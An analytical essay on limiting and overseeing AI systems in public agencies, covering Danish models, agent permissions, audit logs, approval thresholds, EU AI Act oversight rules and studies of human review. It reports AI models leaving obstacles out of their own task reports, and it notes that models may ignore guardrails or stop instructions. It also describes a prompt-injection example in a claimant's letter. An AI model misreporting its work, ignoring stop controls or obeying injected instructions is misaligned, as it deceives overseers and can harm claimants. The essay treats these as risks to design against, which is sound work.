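| Bankruptcy | Probability of bankruptcy | Gradient boosting | What later happens to the company |
| Recommendation | Suggested content on the agency's website | Undecided at the time | Whether visitors find it useful |

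Sector Code also uses a neural network, although checking its output takes more judgement. For example, a company that bakes bread and runs a café might reasonably fit more than one code. But the existing codes were wrong for 25% of companies, so even an imperfect model could help.

Bankruptcy predictions are the hardest to check. A consultant can read a company's accounts and form an opinion, but nothing in them confirms that the company will fail. Waiting doesn't settle the matter either, because the prediction is meant to get help to the company in time, and if the help works, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Consultants in Early Warning Europe, a network that advises struggling companies, use the model in Denmark and elsewhere in the European Union. The agency does not use it and takes no responsibility for what they do with it. The consultants receive training and documentation,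 but one of them compared a data scientist's explanation to teaching brain surgery to "a group of five-year-olds". The model's score would be much harder to defend as grounds for refusing a company something, but here a wrong prediction leads only to unneeded advice or a missed offer of help.

When the model flags a company for possible fraud, a case worker can investigate and may find evidence that doesn't depend on the model. But investigations take time, and investigating only flagged companies doesn't show how many offenders the model misses. To estimate that number, the agency would also have to investigate some of the companies that the model didn't flag.

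### What the study leaves open

Asatiani and colleagues found four of Robbins's five kinds of limit but no discussion of the fifth, which restricts what a system is for. They suggest that nobody needed to discuss it because the law already defines the agency's tasks narrowly. In one of their interviews, however, the lab's chief data scientist did in effect raise a concern about function. The data scientist said that the models were using more data connected to people's incomes, which are confidential in Denmark, and that one model needed extra governance so that the agency would not go "outside our initial intentions".

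The researchers describe the agency's envelopment as successful. Their evidence shows that the agency put several models into use and that its staff could describe sensible limits on them, but they did not measure how often the models were wrong, with or without those limits, or what happened to the companies affected. They acknowledge that they could not follow the long-term effects. The toy animal example shows that the filter solved a real problem, but not how many bad images still get through.

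The agency also paid half the cost of Nagbøl's doctoral post. According to the IT University of Copenhagen, the agency contributed 1,288,388 kroner to the project. Asatiani and colleagues disclose the arrangement, and they probably would not have had such good access without it. Still, an agency's own staff and a researcher it partly funds are less likely than outsiders to find that its controls had failed.

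### The agency's own evaluation framework

Nagbøl also helped the agency build X-RAI, a procedure for checking its models. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes four sets of questions. Before a model goes live, staff set out how it works and what could go wrong, then write a plan for evaluating it. The plan must state what counts as success, preferably as a percentage, and when staff should retrain or mute the model. Once the model is running, staff meet to compare its results with the judgement of a case worker who would normally do the task. They record any change to the threshold and the reason for it, and decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or shut it down. The last set of questions covers retraining, including which old data staff can reuse.

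The agency made the procedure compulsory for every model from the lab. Nagbøl and Müller tested it on nine models, but they tried the evaluation plan on eight, the questions for evaluation meetings on three, and the questions for retraining on two. They reasonably count the agency's adoption of the procedure as a success, but adoption doesn't show that the models made fewer mistakes.

The first set of questions grew into a risk assessment tool. Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher report in *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the agency had deployed 22 AI systems by then. They tried the tool on a document filter, presumably the one that keeps out toy animals, so even a control may need checking. They also tried it on systems that dealt with compensation for businesses, where an error could cost an owner money.

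The office that will use a system first writes down the consequences of each correct and incorrect result. The data scientists then add how often each result occurred in testing, so staff can see whether a rare but serious error matters more than a common but trivial one. Robbins's analysis of emergency calls covered the consequences but not the frequencies. The designers had planned to calculate a risk score automatically, as a Canadian government tool does, but dropped the idea because the answers depended too much on context and on one another.

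Before a system can go live, users and data scientists meet with a facilitator and must answer yes to every question on a final list, such as whether the model is interpretable enough and free from discriminatory bias. This gives the agency a clear point at which to stop a bad project. But the people answering include those who built the system and those who want to use it, and they have wide discretion to decide what counts as "interpretable enough".

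Work on the procedure continued. *X-RAI* (2024), by Nagbøl, Krancher and Müller, came out of a six-year collaboration with the agency and covers how to manage a system over its whole life. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (2025), by Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, describes how the agency keeps checking its systems for drift. The three researchers had designed the risk assessment tool with the agency, so an independent assessment would still be valuable.

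### Three further projects

Rinta-Kahila, one of the researchers on the Danish study, later studied organisations elsewhere with Asadi Someh and other colleagues. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (2025) draws on 15 interviews with 11 people across three projects, two at Australian public agencies and one at a large American company. The Danish study had treated explainability as a fixed property of a model, which the organisation then works around. The later paper focuses more on how data scientists and the staff who know the subject explain things to each other.

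One of the Australian agencies, which collects land tax, wanted to know which taxpayers were likely to fall into debt. A contractor trained the agency's model on about 200 million records covering nearly 100,000 people. As with bankruptcy, nobody can verify future debt by looking at a page. The developers told staff not to let the system send letters automatically, even when it gave a 90% probability of debt. They also combined a neural network with a random forest to show which factors had mattered. This helps, but it explains only the random forest's share of the result.

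The most useful findings explained why some taxpayers had missed the deadline. Some thought they were still on an old payment plan, while others, under 35, had not updated their postal addresses. After the agency began emailing the younger group, more of them paid on time, although Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no figures. The agency did not need individual risk scores to improve how it contacted people.

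The second agency tested a system for spotting patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital waiting room. Its designers assumed that nurses regularly walked round to look at the patients, as the official procedure required, but learned during development that the nurses were too busy. An envelope of limits that relied on those rounds would have had a gap, and studying the model would not have revealed it. People setting limits on a system therefore have to find out how the work is actually done.

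The American company, which had around 80,000 new contractors to assess each year, used a model to check their written safety policies. Its interface highlights the passages behind each result, so a reviewer can read them and disagree. The reviewer can check these passages almost as directly as a signature on a page, but can't tell from them what the model overlooked elsewhere in the document. In an early blind test, the expert who had written the criteria found that the model had caught mistakes in the expert's own assessments, so human checks can also fail, even when the evidence is visible.

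Only two of the three systems were in regular use, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues caution that the long-term effects are unknown. They add that their findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their systems are built. An agency that buys a ready-made chatbot from a company such as OpenAI or Google may have little influence over how explainable it is.

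## Can AI agents and general-purpose models be kept within fixed limits?

Robbins would answer no. To envelop a system, people must know its inputs and functions, and a system that accepts any request on any subject has no fixed set of either. In 2019 this seemed to matter little, because Robbins did not think general AI was on the horizon. Agencies now use language models that will attempt almost any written task, and some let the models act through other software. Agencies can't list in advance what people will send such a system, but they can still decide what it is able to do. Limiting an agent to a few well-chosen tools is often enough to make it acceptable for routine work, provided staff can check the results and reverse the mistakes. This protects people less than the envelope Robbins described, and the protection weakens as the agency adds tools.

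### Open inputs, limited actions

Robbins remarks that AlphaGo can safely receive any input because it can only make legal moves, which suggests a way to limit AI agents. A language model has no list of legal moves, since it can write any text, but an agent changes a record only when ordinary software carries out its request. The model writes something like "change the address on file 1234", and the agency's software either makes the change or rejects the request. People can read and test that software, and it can reject every request that isn't on a list of permitted ones, whatever input led to it.

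A chatbot is harder to limit this way because it affects people through what they read. New York's MyCity chatbot could mislead employers about tips without accessing any records. An agency can restrict a chatbot's sources and topics, but it can't approve every answer beforehand, so it has to test samples.

Agencies can also write instructions for the model, such as "never end a benefit". Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, point out that such guardrails are probabilistic and that a model may ignore them in unusual or hostile cases. One hostile case is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document the model will read. For example, a claimant's letter might contain an instruction to mark the claim as verified. The agent cannot carry out that instruction if it has no means of marking claims as verified.

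*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a task as closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are settled before the task starts. Go is closed. "Notify the customer" is open, because it could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for permission to send it. An older envelope settles all the conditions before the machine starts, whereas an agent settles some of them during the task by looking something up, asking a question or handing the case to a person. Armesto and Kolb work for a software company, and their paper proposes a framework and some hypotheses but doesn't test them on a deployed system.

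### The limits around an agent

Suppose a housing benefit office wants an agent to handle messages from claimants whose circumstances have changed. The table shows what the office could fix in place of each of Robbins's five properties.

| Part of the older envelope | Difficulty with an agent | What the office can fix instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier holds them, and they cover almost everything | Results in a trial environment, for one named version of the model |
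| Inputs | Claimants can write anything | The agent's own identity, and the records it can open |
| Outputs | The model can write any text | Permitted tools, caps on their use, and approval before irreversible steps |
| Function | The model will attempt almost any task | A written description of the job, with tools that serve only that job |
| Boundaries | New situations come up in the middle of a task | Conditions in which the agent must ask or hand over the case |

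**Identity and access.** The office gives the agent its own account rather than a case worker's login. Staff can then tell the agent's actions from a colleague's and withdraw its access without locking anyone else out. The account gives access only to the records the job needs, a principle called least privilege. This agent could read tenancy details but not medical reports.

An agent's account doesn't establish its legal authority to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to access a resource, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper proposes an elaborate system of registration and machine-readable legal documents. An office could start more modestly by recording which official approved the account and under which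 legal power.

**Tools and data.** The office then lists what the agent can do: read a file, draft a reply, change an address, and pass a case to an official. It leaves out any tool for ending a benefit. Each tool also needs limits. If the address tool accepts only addresses from an official register, its possible outputs are easy to describe. A tool that sends free text to any email address would undo these limits, because the agent could send anything it can read to anyone.

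An agent can repeat the same mistake in thousands of files overnight, so it helps to cap how many changes it can make. A benefits office, for example, might allow 200 address changes a day and one per claimant per month. Caps limit the damage a fault can do before someone notices it, but they don't make any single change more likely to be right.

Before going live, the agent works in a trial environment, a copy of the office's system where its actions have no effect. This partly makes up for not knowing which texts the supplier used to train the model, because the office can see how the model handles several hundred of the office's own old cases, including messages in poor English and messages about two problems at once.

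**Approval.** When a step is hard to reverse, such as paying out money, the software holds the agent's request until an official approves it. This works only if the official actually examines the request, which the next section discusses.

Organisations that already use agents describe similar arrangements. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including companies, universities and public bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where someone could check the results and errors were limited or reversible. Many had set points at which an agent must wait for a person.

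The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 organisations. *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a summary on the Korean software forum PyTorchKR, reports that organisations commonly required approval before payments and data deletion. It also reports that the researchers approached 74 organisations, that nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese, and that nobody measured how well the limits worked. Organisations with looser controls may well have been less willing to take part.

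**Stopping and undoing.** A model may not follow an instruction to stop, so a stop control has to cut off the agent's account or tools from outside. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which runs each agent in an isolated space and can quarantine it from separate hardware. An office also needs to know which tasks were half finished when the agent was stopped. Otherwise a claimant might be left with a new address in the housing file and the old one in the payment file.

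Undoing an address change is easy if the software keeps the old address. Armesto and Kolb suggest planning for reversal from the start. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may place a hold on a fare, which it releases if nobody approves the purchase. But restoring a record doesn't always undo the effects on the person. A letter with private details may already have gone to a former partner's home, and a tenant who missed the rent because a payment stopped may face eviction even after the office pays what it owes.

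Robbins's five properties include nothing like stop controls, ways to undo actions, or records. An agency needs these because some errors will get past the other limits when inputs are open.

### Why the agent cannot keep its own record

An agent usually ends a task by writing a summary of what it did. The summary is readable and takes no extra work, but it may omit problems, so an office has good reason not to file it as the record. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the company's new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the same finding from the safety report that OpenAI published with the models. The new models performed much like the earlier one on most of the alignment tests, but were more likely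 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

In the benefit office, the agent might fail to open a tenancy agreement, rely on the claimant's message alone, and report only that it had updated the file. The report would be true, but a case worker would assume that the agent had checked the agreement. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. That makes the reports more useful, but an office still can't tell from a report whether it leaves something out.

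The software that carries out the agent's requests should therefore write the record, somewhere the agent can't edit. For each request, it can store the time, the agent's account, the model version, the tool, the data sent, the result and the name of anyone who approved it. The failed attempt to open the agreement would then appear as a timestamped error. The log shows what the agent did but not why. It will be too long to read in full, so it is most useful when staff search it for particular events, such as address changes that followed a failed document check.

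### How sure is sure enough?

Some limits are yes-or-no rules, while others depend on a judgement, such as whether "I'm staying with my sister for now" reports a change of address. Armesto and Kolb deal with both through what they call a delegation envelope, a range of actions that an organisation has authorised in advance. They compare it with how institutions already delegate, by approving a rule instead of each decision made under it.

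An action is authorised when the agent has understood the task correctly, relies on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method and has the authority to act. In one travel example, the agent may act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin class, if the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. If it isn't clear whether a request falls within these limits, the agent asks. If the request clearly falls outside them, the agent passes it on or does nothing.

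When software has to estimate whether the four conditions hold, an action *a* lies inside the envelope if

Pr(*a* is authorised, given what is known so far) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is a score for how serious the action is, and α is the threshold for that score. The threshold stays the same or rises as actions become more serious.

Suppose the benefit office sets a threshold of 0.95 for changing an address and 0.999 for ending a benefit. If the software estimates a probability of 0.97 in both cases, the agent can change the address but cannot end the benefit, so the benefit case goes to an official.

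Armesto and Kolb don't specify where the thresholds should come from. One simple method is to compare costs. If checking a case costs *c* and an unauthorised action does harm *H*, letting the agent act unchecked is cheaper on average when (1 − *p*)*H* is less than *c*, or when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*H*. If a check costs £5 and a wrong address costs £100 to correct, the threshold is 0.95. If wrongly ending a benefit does £5,000 of harm, it is 0.999. The method assumes that the check always finds the error. It also treats harm to a claimant as something the office can trade against staff time, which many people would reject when the harm is the loss of someone's income.

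The thresholds protect people only if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the actions given a probability of 0.97 are authorised. If the software is overconfident, and only 98% of the actions it rates at 0.999 are authorised, the office will wrongly end about 20 benefits in every 1,000 instead of the one it expected. The formula would not reveal this error, so the office has to compare the estimates with officials' decisions in a sample of the same cases, and repeat the comparison when the cases or the model change.

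For serious actions, that comparison takes many cases. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than once in 20 cases, an office needs about 60 checked cases without an error. For less than once in 1,000, it needs about 3,000, and a small office might not end that many benefits in several years. Higher thresholds are harder for an agency to verify, so for the most serious actions it makes more sense to withhold the tool from the agent than to rely on a very high threshold.

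An agent's limits can also depend too much on wording. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how much an envelope changes when somebody rephrases a rule without altering its meaning. An office could run a similar test on claimants' requests, checking that an agent allowed to act on "I've moved to 12 Mill Lane" may also act on "my new place is 12 Mill Lane".

Finally, "authorised" means only that an action complies with the organisation's current policy. Armesto and Kolb note that the policy may still be unjust or incomplete. An agent that applied an unlawful rule for calculating debts would stay inside its envelope.

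### Many small steps

An agent that is reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole task. If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete about 82% of such tasks without a mistake (0.99²⁰). To reach 99%, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. If the agent misreads a claimant's name at the start, several later steps may go wrong for the same reason. The mistakes are then concentrated in fewer tasks, so more tasks are entirely correct. However the mistakes are spread, the share of fully correct tasks must lie between 80% and 99%. An office can also raise this share by catching mistakes as they happen. If the surrounding software detected and corrected half of them, about 90% of tasks with independent steps would be fully correct.

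A sequence of actions can also be wrong even when each step is allowed. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. In the benefit office, changing a claimant's bank details and releasing a back payment might each be routine, but a fraudster who had taken over the claimant's account would ask for one straight after the other. The office therefore needs rules for whole sequences, such as a waiting period between the two steps or a cap on the total an agent can pay rather than on each payment.

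Armesto and Kolb prove that adding a restriction never enlarges an envelope, as long as nothing else changes. That condition matters in practice because a supplier might offer a new tool together with a new safeguard and present the package as more restrictive. The tool adds new actions, which can also be combined with the old ones, so the agency has to assess the whole envelope again.

### Safety claims with conditions attached

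Limits on an agent's actions do little to prevent omissions. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. They ran it in shadow mode, where it worked on real cases but its results did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule for converting names dropped the accents and other marks from Vietnamese letters. The agent had not exceeded its permissions, since clearing customers was part of its job. The fault was in ordinary software around the model, so examining the model would not have revealed it.

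Tuan and Sanyal define an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must hold at every step, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction or file a report but may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that it has reported them. There are four levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent suggests actions. At the second, it proposes a plan for approval. At the third, it acts within limits and refers uncertain cases, and at the fourth, it acts alone and reports afterwards. Agents at higher levels must pass more tests, with a higher pass mark.

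The definition is useful because it states what a test has to cover, but covering it is difficult. Tuan and Sanyal used language models to write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, and compared them with 125 legal requirements. Their best method, which works from a structured description of each industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements. A common alternative, which invents different kinds of customer, covered 33.1%. The structured method's lead over just asking a model for scenarios was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so describing an industry may not be worth the extra work. An agent could pass all of these tests with more than half of the legal requirements untested, though newer models might produce better tests.

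Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It links each claim to evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder with AI because the traditional argument assumes that nobody changes the system after its approval. An agency that rents a language model often can't promise that, because the supplier may update the model without the agency's agreement.

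The benefit office might honestly claim that version 4 of the agent, running on a named model with four tools, made fewer than one wrong address change per 100 in a trial on last year's messages. The trial no longer supports that claim if the supplier replaces the model, the office adds a tool, or claimants start writing in another language. A contract can require the supplier to keep a version available and give notice before withdrawing it, so that the office can run the old cases through the new model before switching. Lee and colleagues also note that AI safety arguments often rest on a comparison with an existing service that nobody certified. A claim that the agent is no worse than staff means little if the office has never measured how often staff get addresses wrong.

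### Who watches after approval?

Somebody has to notice when these conditions stop holding, and public agencies are poorly organised to do so. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could often veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or moved from prototype to wider use. After approving a project, a unit generally did not keep monitoring it.

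Schmitz and colleagues think agents will strain this arrangement. An agent produces a constant stream of events, and consulting a separate unit is already slow and costly when events are rare. Agents also use data and tools from several departments, so it is harder to tell who should step in. They conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the staff whose work the agent does, with some central coordination. Those staff understand the cases, but the officials also said that colleagues outside the digital units had little time, often had limited digital skills, and saw additional duties as a burden. If these colleagues took on oversight without giving up other work, they would be formally responsible for it but do little of it.

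The officials often found the compliance process adversarial, and some teams cut a project's scope before showing it to the compliance units. They complained about this, but a narrower scope may be just what the agency needs when the project is an AI agent. Projects reportedly went better when compliance specialists sat on the steering team, where they could help choose the limits at the start.

Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. All six officials came from a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. They described existing digital projects, and the researchers inferred their conclusions about agents from these.

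Approval by separate units could still be useful if they approved the agent's limits rather than its individual actions. The agent would need their approval again whenever it was given a new tool, data source or model. Between approvals, case workers would follow a few figures they understand, such as how many address changes claimants had disputed that week. Schmitz and colleagues similarly propose that the software have separate displays for technical specialists and case workers, with the case workers' version written in the language of their job. They also warn designers not to assume that software can observe the whole process, because many offices still do part of it by hand or on old systems.

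### Official guidance and agents in use

Guidance for governments is recent and fairly general. *Governing with agentic AI* comes from an OECD working group that officials formed because they believe agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The paper describes a person's role as setting the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step, so the quality of those boundaries matters more.

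*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) offers more practical advice to American state and local agencies. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published it in August. Its four principles are to define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. Cressman accepts that small teams won't manage everything, and asks them to write down what they have left undone, why, and how they will close the gaps, which gives an auditor something to follow up. The playbook is for people who build agents for non-experts, and it excludes organisations that buy a general chatbot for all their staff. A US government site for agencies that run cash assistance for poor families recommends the playbook as a way to think through where human review remains essential.

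The World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments to start with manageable, high-value tasks. To show what agents could do, it describes a housing benefit application that three agencies assess and approve overnight, with no employee involved. This would be a poor first task because it combines several agencies, an assessment of eligibility and a payment. An agent that only collected the documents and pointed out what was missing would be easier to limit, and might save applicants much of the same delay. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes that each deployment have an authorisation profile, a document close to a written envelope that connects the policy on delegation with the system's design and its supervision.

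Several governments already have agents or are introducing them. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) lists Diia.AI in Ukraine, Bürokratt in Estonia and TAMM in Abu Dhabi, which is building conversational access to multi-agency procedures. Diia.AI's limits fit the pattern in the OECD interviews, since a wrong residency certificate does little harm if somebody notices it, and drivers still make their own payments.

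There is little evidence about how well such limits work. Rystrøm and colleagues found no empirical studies of agents in their review, and the OECD interviews rely on organisations' accounts of their own controls. Agencies could learn more from three measures than from numbers of users or documents issued: how often staff refuse or undo an agent's actions, how long an error lasts before anyone finds it, and how many errors the affected person has to report because no control caught them. An agency that keeps its records outside the agent already has most of the data for the first two.

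## Does human review catch an AI system's errors?

An agency that holds an AI agent's payments until an official approves them relies on that official to notice the wrong ones. Officials sometimes do notice a system's errors. For example, child-protection staff in Pennsylvania often overruled risk scores that a software fault had distorted. But in a large European experiment, hiring and lending professionals who were free to ignore a discriminatory system still shifted their choices toward its recommendations. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so review can increase an agency's errors.

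### Approving, monitoring and supervising

"Human oversight" covers several jobs. A case worker may approve or reject each decision before it takes effect, as DWP's staff do with requests for advances that its model marks as high risk. If a system is busier, someone may let it run, monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. Managers may also supervise the whole programme, deciding whether to use the system, for which cases, and when to withdraw it. Practitioners often call these arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, respectively.

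People find different errors depending on whether they review single decisions or overall results. An official who checks one refusal may find a payslip that the model ignored, but can't tell from a single file that the model refuses single parents twice as often as couples. A manager can see that pattern in a year's figures, which don't show the ignored payslip. Researchers have mostly tested people who accept or reject individual recommendations, so there is much less evidence about how well monitoring and supervision work.

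### What the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal standard is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended to July 2026, providers (those who develop a system or put it on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must reach the agency in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

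- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the agency to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments adopted in June 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, policing and access to essential services. The amendments also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

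Article 14 mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, with little on how well they must do it. Overseers can know about automation bias and still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether staff notice wrong recommendations. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar requirements that are even less specific.

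Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly accepted 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1%. But they look at the same photographs, and a face that fools one will often fool the other, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 10%.

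### How review can add errors

Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong, and reviewers then check every case. They correct 150 (30%) of the wrong decisions but also overturn 190 (2%) of the 9,500 correct ones. The agency ends up with 500 − 150 + 190 = 540 errors, 40 more than without review.

These reviewers are not especially careless, since they leave 98% of the right decisions as they are. The trouble is that right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of wrongful overturning produces many new errors. If *e* is the share of decisions the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right decisions that they overturn, review reduces errors only when

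*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

The break-even rate of wrongful overturning is therefore *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*), which in the example is 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 1.6%. The table shows the rate for other models, and for reviewers who catch 80% of errors.

| Share of decisions the model gets wrong | Break-even if reviewers catch 30% | Break-even if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
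| 5% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 20% |

Human review is thus hardest to justify, at least as a way of reducing errors, when the model is already very accurate. An agency that improves its model may need to change its review process, because reviewers who were useful with the old version could introduce more errors than they correct with the new one.

When a reviewer overturns a yes-or-no decision, they either correct an error or create one, so review reduces errors if and only if more than half of the overturned decisions were wrong. In the example, reviewers overturned 340 decisions, of which only 150 (44%) were wrong.

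Review works better when reviewers are sent the cases where errors are concentrated. Suppose the model refused 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and 300 of its 500 errors are among those refusals. If the same reviewers check only the refusals, they correct 90 errors and overturn 34 right decisions, so the total number of errors falls from 500 to 444. This is a fifth of the work of checking every claim and leaves fewer errors, because 15% of the decisions they see are wrong instead of 5%. But nobody checks the 200 claims the model wrongly approved, and some of those claimants may later have to repay the money.

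Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 150 corrections had restored benefits to people who needed them, and the 190 new errors were small overpayments, an agency could reasonably prefer 540 errors to 500. To decide, it would have to know which kinds of error its reviewers correct and which they create.

### Staff who corrected faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence from real decisions. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 the county's screening tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software wrongly read some items in families' records as zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been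 and compared them with what staff did. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out those in which the law or an open investigation gave staff no choice.

The staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. With the tool, they investigated 71% of the cases that the correctly calculated score put in the highest-risk group, up from 58% before.

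Staff still used their own judgment. The software labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Even so, they investigated only 66% of the cases with this label, and 57% of those where the label was a mistake.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff corrected for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale.

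This is encouraging, but the fault was unusually easy to catch. Staff had heard the call and could see in the county's records the family history that the software had read as zero. If the model had instead learned a wrong pattern from old cases, nothing in the records would have contradicted it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also treat the recalculated score as the right answer, although it is only a better prediction. More than half of the families mistakenly labeled "mandatory" were still investigated, though some of them might have been investigated without the label.

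De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience also mattered. These call workers had learned to make decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. Nobody knows whether staff who had never worked without the score would do as well. An agency could gradually lose this skill without changing its oversight rules.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, also found that workers using the Allegheny tool made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made on its own. The county had sent them a corrected dataset after their original study, and the main finding held when they repeated the analysis.

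In another child-protection service, the algorithm helped the workers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to the algorithm reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype, but the experiment did not test this directly. Neither result shows that the decisions became more accurate, because a gap between groups can narrow while mistakes in individual cases increase.

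### Following the advice that suits you

Researchers have found that people overseeing AI systems can show selective adherence, meaning they follow advice that fits what they already believe and disregard the rest. People often discuss oversight as if automation bias were the only danger.

In two experiments on teacher evaluation, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later round with Dutch civil servants did not find the effect of ethnicity, possibly because it took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials were unusually alert to discrimination.

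Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition. This tendency gives some protection against bad advice, because an officer who knows the area may reject it, but it also means a fair system will do little to correct an officer's prejudices.

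The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as "applicants". They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return money that someone had lent them. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" models also used gender and nationality.

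Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. Roughly a third received no advice, a third received advice from the fair model, and a third received advice from the generic model. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

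The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. But the advice did change their choices. Without it, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

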